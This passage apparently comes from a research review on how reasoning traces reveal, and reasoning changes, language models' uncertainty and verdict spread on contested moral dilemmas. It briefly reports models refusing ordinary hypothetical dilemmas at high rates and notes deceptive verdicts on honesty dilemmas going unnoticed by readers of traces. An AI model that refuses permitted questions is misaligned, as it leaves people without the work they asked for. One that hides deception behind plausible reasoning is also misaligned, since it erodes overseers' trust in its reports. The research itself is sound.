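A longer trace might mean a harder decision. Length is the simplest signal, since it needs only a count of reasoning tokens, and Pandey and colleagues included it as a baseline. Averaged over their 21 combinations of model and question set, length had an AUROC of 0.696 for spotting wrong answers. On the general-reasoning questions alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.524 for Qwen3-14B, barely better than chance, to 0.827 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

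The thinking budget also changes the length of a trace, so lengths are comparable only under the same setting. A trace on the nurse dilemma may run long because the model considers the doctors, the hospital's policy and the law as well as the family, even if none of them changes its leaning. No one seems to have tested whether models write longer traces on dilemmas where their verdicts split.

### Uncertainty about the next token

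Researchers who can run a model themselves can look beneath the words, at how uncertain the model was about each token as it wrote. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, compute three measures at every position:

- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is 0.5
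- the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to the model's parameters, which estimates how much p would change if training had left the parameters slightly different

They compute each measure for the next token and again for the model's eventual final answer. They reduce each of the six resulting curves to five numbers: its average over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line through it, and how well that line fits. A logistic regression on these 30 numbers, the "uncertainty trace profile", predicts whether the final answer is correct.

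On school arithmetic, the regression reached an AUROC between 0.727 and 0.807 across five models, and up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces. On small logic puzzles, AUROC ranged from 0.519 for Qwen 2.5 to 0.799 for Llama 3.1. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each wrote one greedy trace per question.

Like TrAC's regression, this one needs marked answers, so it can't be trained on dilemmas. The raw curves are available for any question, but next-token entropy is mostly about wording. The chain rule for entropy makes this precise. If a model samples its traces at temperature 1, the next-token entropies along a trace add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole distribution of traces:

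H(c | q) = average over traces of Σ H(next token | q, text so far)

If the average is 0.3 bits per token, a trace of 656 tokens carries about 197 bits of uncertainty, and a choice between two verdicts can account for at most 1 of them. More than 99% of the uncertainty is therefore about other things, such as whether the next sentence begins "The family" or "Her relatives". The curves for the final answer avoid this problem because they track the probability of the verdict itself, but they need an extra pass through the model at every token. Grünefeld and colleagues found that most of the predictive power for correctness came from the next-token curves.

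### Arguments for each side

Another approach ignores tone and collects the arguments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, extract them from a trace in three steps:

1. A language model reads the trace and lists each statement that bears on an option, labelled as supporting or opposing it.
2. Two other programs split the trace into clauses.
3. Each listed statement is replaced by the clause it most resembles, which keeps the language model from inventing or embellishing arguments.

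An annotator also made lists by hand for ten traces from each set of questions. Clause matching brought the automatic lists closer to the annotator's, raising the similarity score on the inference questions from 0.68 to 0.81.

Chen and colleagues used questions on which people disagree. Of these, 500 asked whether one sentence follows from another and were each labelled by 100 people, and 250 were about social situations and common sense, with five ratings for each option. A small judge model ranked the options with and without the extracted statements, and Chen and colleagues compared its rankings with the human one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adding statements from DeepSeek R1's traces raised τ for a Qwen judge from 0.50 to 0.61 on inference, from 0.55 to 0.65 on social questions and from 0.54 to 0.61 on common sense.

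Those figures use only supporting statements. Adding opposing statements made the predictions worse in most settings, and using opposing statements alone made them worse still. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because rejections of an option in the traces are vague, while endorsements are explicit. In the nurse's case, it may therefore be better to count "she would lose the chance to say goodbye" as a reason for telling and to leave out a remark like "withholding seems less ideal".

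This evidence is more relevant to dilemmas than a test against an answer key, because the target was human disagreement. It shows that a trace contains the considerations that divide people, but not that the model's answers would split in the same proportions as people's over a hundred traces.

### Types of moral reason

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, sort moral arguments by type instead of by the side they support. Consequentialist reasons appeal to outcomes, and deontological ones to duties, rights and rules. After reading about 100 model responses, they drew up eight reasons of each type, such as saving the most lives or treating everyone equally. A judge model labels the reasons in each trace, and its labels matched human annotation with an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is a perfect match). The summary score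 is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to 1.

The study applied the method to 640 versions of a dilemma in which a driverless car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The score averaged 0.05 when models reasoned before deciding, compared with 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards. Models that reasoned first also chose the larger group more often, and across models, the types of reason tracked the choices more closely. This suggests that a trace written before the verdict is a better guide to the choice than an explanation added later, though the correlation can't establish that the stated reasons caused the choice.

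A model that scores near 0 isn't necessarily undecided between two moral theories. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B scored −0.01, an almost exact balance, yet it saved the larger group every time the groups differed in size. The score is an average over all the dilemmas, including those with equal groups, so the contrast may be less stark than it looks. The labels on a model's reasons also don't reliably show which side it takes. Equal treatment is a deontological reason, but models that cited it more often also saved the larger group more often.

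The nurse's case would need a new list, since the existing one covers matters like the number of lives and the age of the victims. The case would also have reasons of both types on each side. A right to the truth and a chance to say goodbye favour telling, while respect for the family's wishes and fear of despair favour withholding.

### Confidence stated in words

The most direct method is to ask the model how sure it is. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is meaningful without reasoning behind it. They put 270 questions, nearly all factual or mathematical, to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They controlled the reasoning length by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or, if the model stopped early, adding "Wait," and making it continue.

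Without reasoning, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from errors, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, confidence became more informative even though accuracy did not improve. For comparison, the entropy of ten short answers sampled without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.88.

Podolak and Verma then gave the chain of thought alone to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers the chain had considered and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of that prediction as a measure of doubt. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek's stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written out, and that it has no internal measure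 of confidence to draw on.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The system prompt told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and a sample trace contains the phrase "I'm pretty confident about that", so the reader could pick up confidence that DeepSeek had already stated. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often flagged different questions. The ten short answers also worked, which shows that the uncertainty was present in the model before any reasoning, even though the model couldn't report it.

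The result may not carry over to dilemmas either. On honesty dilemmas, raters who saw the reasoning up to the decision recognised only about half of the deceptive verdicts, so someone reading the nurse's trace might do much worse than someone reading a trace about trivia.

Whether still deeper reasoning improves stated confidence depends on whether it improves the answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* measured this with the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

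ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Raising reasoning effort from low to high on graduate-level science questions increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%, averaged over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy barely rose, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. Neither changed much on easier questions. Confidence increased in answers that stayed wrong at every reasoning depth, as an earlier section described.

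These findings are consistent with Podolak and Verma's, because AUROC measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, not whether confidence matches accuracy. DeepSeek's average confidence was about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. That difference is useful, but DeepSeek's overall average confidence was near 89%, while only 63% of its answers were correct.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* also tested introspective uncertainty quantification, in which a fresh copy of the model reads the first copy's trace and reports how confident it is in the answer, without changing the answer. The prompt came in three versions: a neutral one, one that asked the fresh copy to look for flaws in the trace, and one that asked for flaws and left out the first copy's confidence. On average, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse, and the critical ones generally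 improved it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini benefited, but Claude became more overconfident, giving nearly twice as many answers a confidence between 90% and 95%.

In the nurse's case, asking the model for flaws in an argument for telling will nearly always bring up the family's side, and its confidence would then fall simply because it was asked for objections. Even a plain request for confidence is ambiguous on a dilemma. "90%" could be the model's estimate that telling is right, or its estimate that it will give the same answer next time. It is unsafe to assume the second meaning, because Podolak and Verma cite earlier findings that a model can give one answer with 100% confidence and a different one with 95% on the next run.

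### What each signal has been tested against

Researchers have validated four of these signals only against correct answers to mathematics, logic, science and factual questions. None of the tests in the table compared a signal with how often a model's verdict on a dilemma changes between fresh traces.

| Signal | Tested against | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | Correct answers | Science, general reasoning, academic subjects |
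| Trace length | Correct answers | The same |
| Uncertainty trace profile | Correct answers | School arithmetic, logic puzzles |
| Stated confidence, including introspection | Correct answers | Factual, mathematical, scientific and general questions |
| Supporting statements | Human disagreement | Inference, social situations, common sense |
| Rechecking | Stability across prompt formats | Everyday moral disputes |
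| Types of moral reason | The model's choices | Driverless-car dilemmas |

### One trace, three scores

Here is a short invented trace on the nurse's case, from a model that was also asked for its confidence:

> She has a right to know. She would want the chance to say goodbye. If she found out later, she would stop trusting the staff. On the other side, the family has known her for decades. The news would take away her hope. The nurse also needs the family's cooperation for the rest of her care. Her direct question outweighs their request. The nurse should tell her. Confidence: 90%.

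| Score | Calculation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0 / (0 + 1) = 0 | No doubt |
| Stated confidence | 90/10, or 0.47 bits | Some doubt |
| Supporting statements | 4 for telling and 3 for withholding, or 0.99 bits | An almost even split |

Small edits can alter the first score without changing the argument. If the fifth sentence began "Perhaps the news would", the ratio would be 1. Adding "let me check" after it would then lower the ratio to 0.5. The third score gives every statement equal weight, although one sentence in the trace ranks the patient's question above the family's request. Leaving out that sentence, which is more a conclusion than a new reason, would make the split exactly even.

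All three scores also come from a single trace, so none of them measures the spread between traces. Measuring that spread from the text would require many traces, and a researcher who had them could count their verdicts instead.

### Balanced traces and undecided models

A trace that gives both sides their due doesn't necessarily show that the model could have gone either way, because a balanced survey may simply be how models write about ethics. *MOREBENCH* (2025), which scores models' reasoning on moral scenarios using criteria written by moral philosophers, provides some direct evidence of this. It includes a trace in which Claude Opus 4.1 writes that it "should provide a balanced analysis". The model planned that balance for its response, so it reveals little about how close the call is.

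Reasoning can also be balanced when its verdict was chosen in advance. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning towards a randomly assigned verdict in each of 30 cases, and other experts do the same for the opposite verdict. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Good reasoning of this kind covers the considerations whichever verdict it reaches, so a reader who judged only its thoroughness could not tell that the writer had started from the conclusion.

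The quality of traces is also only loosely connected to that of final responses. *MOREBENCH* compared the average quality of the two across 14 models. The correlation was 0.472 with scores adjusted for length (p = 0.08) and 0.209 without the adjustment (p = 0.47), so neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. Because these correlations compare models, they can't show whether a particular trace matches its answer. For closed models, the "trace" was also usually a generated summary.

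However, rechecking in a moral trace can reflect a hard dilemma as well as a model's habit. If it were just a habit, each model would recheck at its own rate, regardless of the dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that when one model rechecked on a scenario, the others did so 85.2% of the time, so something in the scenarios was prompting it. The models also agreed with one another only 24.6% of the time on the scenarios that drew the most rechecking, against 81.7% on the others. But QwQ-32B, which rechecked in 63% of its traces, also had the least stable verdicts of the four reasoning models tested, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe its frequent "but wait" as performative.

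The better argument for reading traces is that they contain information that a probability can't. Suppose two models split 65/35 on the nurse case. One model's traces disagree about whether the patient really wants to know, and the other's disagree about whether a family may make that decision for her. Their answers have the same entropy, but the fact that the patient once said "don't tell me if it's bad" would be much more relevant to the first disagreement than to the second.

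To find out which disagreement a model has, a researcher can extract the deciding reason from each of a hundred traces and tabulate it against the verdict. The table would show, for example, that most of the 35 traces ending in withholding rest on the family's knowledge of the patient. The stated reason may not have affected the verdict, but the researcher can test this by adding to the case that the relatives have barely seen the patient in years. If the number of traces ending in withholding then falls from 35 to 10, the reason mattered, whereas if it stays at 35, the model was citing the family's knowledge without relying on it.

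## Whether reasoning widens or narrows the spread on contested dilemmas

A researcher can measure how reasoning affects a model's moral uncertainty by comparing how divided the model is on the nurse's case when it answers immediately and when it reasons first. There are four kinds of disagreement to measure, and reasoning can reduce one while increasing another.

### Four kinds of spread

Take two answers to the nurse's case and ask how likely they are to differ. That depends on where the answers come from:

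- Within a trace: the model gives both answers after the same finished trace.
- Between traces: the model writes a fresh trace for each answer, from the same prompt.
- Between wordings: the same model answers two prompts that put the same question differently.
- Between models: two models answer the same prompt.

If a model recommends telling with probability p, two fresh runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the probability is p on one wording and p′ on another, one run on each will disagree with probability

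p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)

This rate exceeds the average of the two same-prompt rates by exactly (p − p′)², which measures the spread between wordings. If p′ is instead a second model's probability, the same formula gives the spread between models.

Suppose two models answer the nurse's case without reasoning first, and both recommend telling in 90% of runs on one wording and 50% on another. After reasoning, one model recommends telling in 90% of runs on both wordings, and the other in 50% of runs on both. At the end of each reasoning trace, both models assign a probability of 0.99 to the verdict that trace reached.

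| Two answers from | Disagree, answering at once | Disagree, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, one trace | 34% | 2% |
| One model, one prompt, fresh traces | 34% | 34% |
| One model, two wordings | 50% | 34% |
| Two models, one prompt | 34% | 50% |

A model that answers at once writes no trace, so its first two figures are the same by definition. Researchers who each measured a different kind of spread could report that reasoning narrowed it, widened it or left it unchanged, and all be right.

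A change in the model's leaning, such as the move towards honesty that Yuan and colleagues found, can leave the spread unchanged.

### Repeated runs on the trolley and the footbridge

The largest sets of repeated verdicts that include reasoning models cover the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it kills one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that a reasoning model from OpenAI gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, more often sacrificing one person to save five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with two models that answer directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two that reason first,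 o3 and o3-mini.

Himmelreich sent the original prompt 1,000 times per model and dilemma. The prompt named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" (or the footbridge equivalent) and required a yes or no answer. Nine days later, he tried other wordings with 100 calls each. One reversed the order of "Yes or No", another described the scene in full, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible.

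On the trolley problem, the reasoning models were close to uniform. o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever in all 1,000 calls and in all 700 calls across seven wordings. Apart from some refusals and unclear replies, o3 endorsed it in all but one of 700 calls. GPT-4o's answers varied far more with the wording. It said yes 100 times out of 100 when the prompt described the scene, but when the prompt asked "Should you pull the lever?", it said yes 38 times and no 59 times. GPT-4o-mini looked unanimous because it tended to say yes, even when the question was negated and "yes" meant leaving the lever alone.

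The footbridge divided the reasoning models. When the prompt described the scene, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini said no in all 100 runs. o3-mini said yes 71 times and no 29 times, while o3 said yes 43 times, said no 27 times and refused 30 times. Pfeffer and colleagues had seen a similar split in o1-mini, which OpenAI has since retired. In 1,000 calls it said yes 40% of the time and no 19% of the time, and most of the rest were refusals. (In 28 calls it took the footbridge for a real emergency and referred the user to mental health services.)

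The next table gives the chance that two runs chosen at random from Himmelreich's footbridge data disagree, leaving out refusals.

| Model | Two runs on "Should I push?", scene described | Two runs on "Is it morally permissible?" | One run on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 15% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 42% | 50% | 49% |
| o3 | 48% | 17% | 59% |

o3-mini is divided on both questions, and changing the question adds almost nothing to its disagreement. GPT-4o-mini is nearly certain on each question, but in opposite directions. That may not be incoherent, because one can think that pushing is permissible without advising anyone to do it. Part of the last column therefore reflects a different moral question and not just a different form of words.

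These figures don't show that reasoning caused the split. GPT-4o and o3 also differ in their training, and OpenAI has since replaced all four models. But the same two reasoning models gave nearly uniform answers on the trolley and divided ones on the footbridge, so whether a reasoning model is divided depends on the dilemma.

Wording can hide the division altogether. On the original footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused 88.5% of the time and answered yes only 3.4% of the time, so using that prompt alone would mainly measure refusals.

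Himmelreich also found by accident that GPT-4o said yes to the original trolley prompt in 30% of calls on 5 March 2026 and in 14% on 14 March, although the prompt and model version were identical. Within the first session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the calls. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filtering. Refusals and unclear replies rose from 49% to 69% of calls, which accounts for most of the fall. Among the calls that got an answer, the share of yes fell from 59% of 510 to 45% of 31, but 31 answers are too few to show whether the model's leaning had changed. If someone collected answers without reasoning one week and with reasoning the next, a drift like this could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

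### The same model with thinking on and off

Madur removed the difference between models by switching thinking on and off in each of five: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The main statistic was Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement among several raters:

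α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Across all 100 scenarios, it was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with thinking on.

With thinking off, the models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including the footbridge, flag desecration and an inheritance tax. On these, α rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking on, though the 95% interval for the increase (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. The average number of model pairs that agreed on a scenario, out of ten possible, rose from 5.4 to 6.7, with agreement rising on ten scenarios, falling on four and staying the same on seven. This result was significant on its own (p = 0.026), but Madur says it would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

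Some of the rise would probably appear even if thinking did nothing. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with thinking off, and cases selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time (regression to the mean). As regression to the mean would also predict, α fell from 1 to 0.95 with thinking on for the other 79 scenarios, on which the models had been unanimous, because one model disagreed with the others on four of them. A second round with thinking off would have shown how large this effect is, but the study didn't include one.

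Thinking reversed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios each for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Only four of these reversals, about 25 in total, fell on the 79 unanimous scenarios. On the disputed scenarios, thinking reversed about a fifth of the models' verdicts.

The models also labelled their own reasoning with one of six ethical frameworks, such as utilitarian or deontological, and those labels changed on 9% to 19% of scenarios. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. That may be right, but the labels were also noisier. Across three runs of the same model in the same mode, the labels varied on 4 to 22 scenarios, while the verdicts varied on 0 to 7.

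The amount of reasoning with thinking on also varied widely between models. On average, Claude wrote 33 reasoning tokens per call, GPT-5.5 wrote 84, Gemini 532, DeepSeek 912 and Qwen 2,639. Thirty-three tokens is a sentence or two, so Claude's 1% is almost no evidence about extended reasoning. Gemini's "off" setting was its minimal thinking level.

The study can't tell us whether reasoning changes the spread between traces, for reasons that lie in its design:

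- It drew three samples per scenario, and a model that splits 70/30 gives three identical verdicts more than a third of the time.
- It ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0, so each of them writes nearly the same trace every time.
- It reduced the three verdicts to a majority, which removes whatever spread was left.

What it measured was the spread between models.

### Wordings and models

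There is better evidence that reasoning narrows the spread between wordings, at least when the differences in wording are superficial. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A coherent model that answers yes to one should answer no to the other. Huang scored the inconsistency from −1 to 1, where 0 is coherent and −1 means always answering no to both questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without thinking, and an 8,000-token thinking budget moved the score 0.70 closer to zero. Many of its answers without thinking were unreadable, so the −0.91 is less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5's score moved 0.31 closer to zero.

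The improvement was uneven. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.01 with no reasoning, 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost most of its preference for the option in a particular position but kept its preference for a particular answer word.

These findings do not show that reasoning settles moral questions. When a model answers no to both "approve" and "oppose", the inconsistency comes from the form of the question, and correcting it does not show how divided the model is on the dilemma.

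The four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on Reddit disputes still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across three prompt formats. Models without reasoning changed 22% to 28% between pairs of structured formats, but they were different models, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning.

In the models without reasoning, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. A researcher who finds that thinking changes one verdict in five should therefore first check how many verdicts change without any relevant change to the prompt.

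Madur also tested sets of scenarios that differed only in who was involved. With thinking on, the share of sets with inconsistent verdicts fell from 30% to 10% for DeepSeek and from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, but there were only ten sets, so each change amounts to one or two sets. In a set about stealing food, DeepSeek without thinking excused an unemployed parent whose children hadn't eaten for two days but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. This counts as an inconsistency, though many people would draw the same line, and a model that stopped drawing it would have a smaller spread without being any better at ethics.

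*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides indirect evidence on the spread between models. Takemoto tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and estimated how much nine factors, such as age and the number of people, shifted each configuration's choices. He then measured the distance between those nine estimates and the human ones from the original Moral Machine survey. Reasoning variants were closer to the human profile, particularly among smaller models. This suggests that reasoning brings models together, since two models close to the human profile must also be fairly close to each other.

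The finding that reasoning moves models closer to the human profile is little evidence of how much their answers vary across repeated runs. The human profile is an average over people who disagree, so a model can move closer to it by choosing less uniformly. The finding also may not generalise to other dilemmas. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reports that models without reasoning matched human intuitions better on taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between AI principles, while reasoning models favoured consequentialist or rule-based choices.

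Himmelreich's footbridge data give a small example of the spread between models. With the scene described, a run of o3 and a run of o3-mini disagree 45% of the time, the same as the average for two runs of one model. Both models lean toward the same answer by similar margins, so switching between them adds almost no uncertainty beyond the variation within each model.

### Does the trace narrow the answers, or does the training?

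If reasoning models turn out to give less varied verdicts, writing a trace might be pushing every run towards the same answer. Alternatively, the training that taught the model to write traces might have narrowed the range of answers it gives, with or without a trace. No one has separated these two causes for moral dilemmas, but experiments on other questions have partly done so.

#### Transplanting traces

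In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen and colleagues gave one model's reasoning traces to another. They used ChaosNLI, a set of language questions on which people disagree, each answered by 100 annotators. Some questions ask whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a short text, and others ask which of two hypotheses better explains a story.

Seven reasoning models with open weights wrote a trace for each question. Every model then answered after reading each of the seven traces, its own included, which gave 49 combinations. Chen and colleagues explained the score y of each combination with an additive formula:

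y(i, j) = overall mean + effect of reading model i + effect of trace writer j + remainder

They then worked out how much of the variation in y came from each part. The results for the MNLI questions, one of the two three-option sets, were:

| What they scored | Variation due to the trace | Variation due to the reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Distance from the human distribution | 8.7% | 83.3% |
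| Match with the human ranking of options | 13.1% | 71.1% |

Different models reached almost the same accuracy when they read the same traces. If that holds for dilemmas, models would seldom disagree about what a given trace supports, so their disagreement after reasoning would come mostly from having written different traces.

For the 30 moral dilemmas on which experts had argued for both verdicts, *MOREBENCH* gave each model the reasoning for its own choice and then the reasoning for the opposite one. It concludes that the content of the reasoning trace can materially change the final action.

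The trace's influence on accuracy comes mostly from its later text. On MNLI, the trace explained 4% of the variation in accuracy when the researchers kept only the first half, 38% when they kept 80%, 65% when they kept 90%, and 99.5% when they kept all of it. Traces usually state their conclusion in the last tenth, so part of what the transplant moves from one model to another is a sentence announcing the answer.

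The other two scores suggest that the trace picks the winner and the model's own tendencies decide how the remaining probability is shared out. The ranking result is sound as far as it goes, but the result about distances depends on an unusual way of turning the model's scores into probabilities. Instead of the softmax function, Chen and colleagues divided each option's logit by the sum of the logits. An invented example with three logits shows what this does:

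| Method | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Softmax | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Add 10 to each, then divide by the sum | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Softmax at temperature 10 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The model in this example is 99% sure of A, but dividing by the sum makes it look almost undecided. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the model's behavior, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but it does change the result of the division. The typical size of the logits varies between models, so dividing by the sum could create differences between models that have nothing to do with their uncertainty, and the analysis would attribute them to the reading model.

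Chen and colleagues defend the method by arguing that it preserves the entropy of the original logits, which softmax can alter. But logits have no entropy until some function converts them to probabilities. As a check, the researchers repeated the MNLI analysis using softmax at temperature 10 and got a similar split, with 77.1% due to the reading model and 13.3% due to the trace. That temperature also flattens the probabilities, as the last row shows, and they report no result at temperature 1. It therefore remains open whether a trace determines how sure a model is in the ordinary sense.

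The ranking result doesn't depend on this choice, but it is of little use for a two-way dilemma. Once the trace has fixed the top answer in the nurse's case, only one option is left, so there is nothing to rank. On the two-option questions in ChaosNLI, the trace accounted for 99.4% of the variation in ranking as well.

#### Removing the trace

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the training stage at which models' outputs lose variety. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint released after each stage. One branch, Think, is trained on 2.3 million example reasoning traces generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Another branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

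For each of 15 tasks, the study drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and removed the reasoning traces. It then measured how far apart the final answers were in meaning, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector.

- The stage that trained Think on example traces removed 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.
- The later stages changed little, and the finished Think model kept 38%.
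- RL-Zero kept 93%.

To test whether writing the reasoning trace caused the loss of diversity, they ran the Think models with an empty thinking block, which made them answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school arithmetic and 32 on geometry, but diversity did not recover, apart from small increases on story writing and one instruction-following test. They conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights and that switching a reasoning model to direct answers can't undo it.

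On this evidence, comparing one model with thinking on and off could show no change in spread even if learning to reason had narrowed the spread in both modes. The loss was especially steep on two sets that test for a range of perspectives, at 78% on PRISM, which covers contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

The study, though, measured how much the answers varied as texts, not how often they reached opposite verdicts. "The nurse should tell her" and "The nurse should not tell her" are close in wording and subject, so a measure of this kind may place them near each other. The PRISM results hint at this problem. Although the Think model's answers had become much more alike as texts, a separate program that checks pairs of answers for contradiction still found that, on balance, they contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether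 this reflects real plurality or incoherence. Either way, a 78% loss of textual diversity need not mean a 78% loss of moral disagreement.

An empty thinking block is an unusual input for a model trained to reason, so the model's direct answers may differ from those it would give if it had also been trained to answer without reasoning.

#### A hint from moral dilemmas

One of Huang's side experiments comes closer to the question, because it used moral dilemmas and kept the model fixed. Huang turned the models' numerical ratings of each dilemma into a stance θ between −1 and 1. He then fitted the probability of choosing the cost–benefit option, meaning the option that breaks a moral rule for the greater good, with a logistic curve:

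P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

Here m is the effect of the wording, and s measures how gradually the choice changes with the stance. When s is small, a slight leaning produces a near-certain verdict. In an open-weight model, s was between 0.27 and 0.30, and it halved when the model deliberated. If we ignore m, a model with a mild stance of 0.2 would choose the option it favors 66% of the time at s = 0.3 and 79% at s = 0.15. The chance that two answers disagree would fall from 45% to 33%, even though the stance hadn't changed.

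That looks like narrowing, but Huang took these probabilities from the model's logits. If a finished trace was in the context at the time, some of the sharpening may be the conditioning effect described earlier. The footbridge results suggest widening. Quite possibly, reasoning narrows the spread of verdicts in some models and widens it in others, depending on the range of arguments each one learned to write.

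### A comparison that could answer the question

None of these studies has every feature needed to show what reasoning does to the spread between traces on contested dilemmas. Himmelreich drew enough runs but compared different models. Madur kept the models fixed but drew three runs. An experiment could combine their strengths as follows:

1. Use models with downloadable weights and a thinking switch, so that the weights stay the same and no provider can change anything halfway through.
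2. Pick 50 contested dilemmas by how people divided on them, and add 20 on which people agree. Picking them by the models' own answers would invite regression to the mean.
3. Write four versions of each dilemma, using two phrasings and both orders of the options. All of them should ask what the person should do, and none should switch to asking what is permissible.
4. Run each version in four conditions: answering at once, a filler task, short thinking and long thinking.
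5. Draw 25 fresh runs per version and condition at temperature 1, in random order, so that any drift affects all conditions equally.
6. Record the verdict or refusal and the number of reasoning tokens, as in the earlier sampling procedure.

The filler task separates the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of length. It resembles the control condition in *Principled Under Pressure*, where the model restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. For the nurse's case, the model would describe the ward, the patient and the family's request, and then choose. If the filler narrows the spread as much as thinking does, the cause is something other than weighing the arguments. *Principled Under Pressure* also found that, for OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect of reasoning, so it would be worth adding a fifth condition in which the model lists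 the two considerations without weighing them.

For a version on which k of n answers recommend telling, the chance that two runs disagree has a simple estimate:

D = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

D is correct on average even for small samples, so it needs no correction, unlike entropy computed from the counts. The main result is D after long thinking minus D when the model answers immediately, averaged over the versions and then over the contested dilemmas. A positive difference means reasoning widens the spread between runs. The same data also give the spread between wordings, by comparing runs on different versions, and the spread between models, by comparing runs of different models. As before, the split excludes refusals, and their rate is reported beside it.

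Adding dilemmas reduces uncertainty about the average effect of thinking more than adding runs does. Suppose that models split about 65/35 on average and that the true effect of thinking varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 50 dilemmas and 25 runs per version, the average effect is uncertain by about 4.3 points either way. Quadrupling the runs reduces that only to 4.2, while doubling the dilemmas reduces it to 3.1. The whole design takes 28,000 runs per model, or about 14 million tokens at 656 tokens for each run that writes something before its answer.

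Finding the cause requires two additions to the experiment. In the first, one model answers after being given another model's reasoning traces, with the concluding sentences removed. If two models split differently on the nurse's case and each adopts the other's split when given the other's traces, the difference lies in the content of the traces. The second addition is to repeat the experiment on each released checkpoint of a model family such as Olmo 3. If the spread shrinks between checkpoints in both the thinking and direct conditions, that would suggest that training is the cause.

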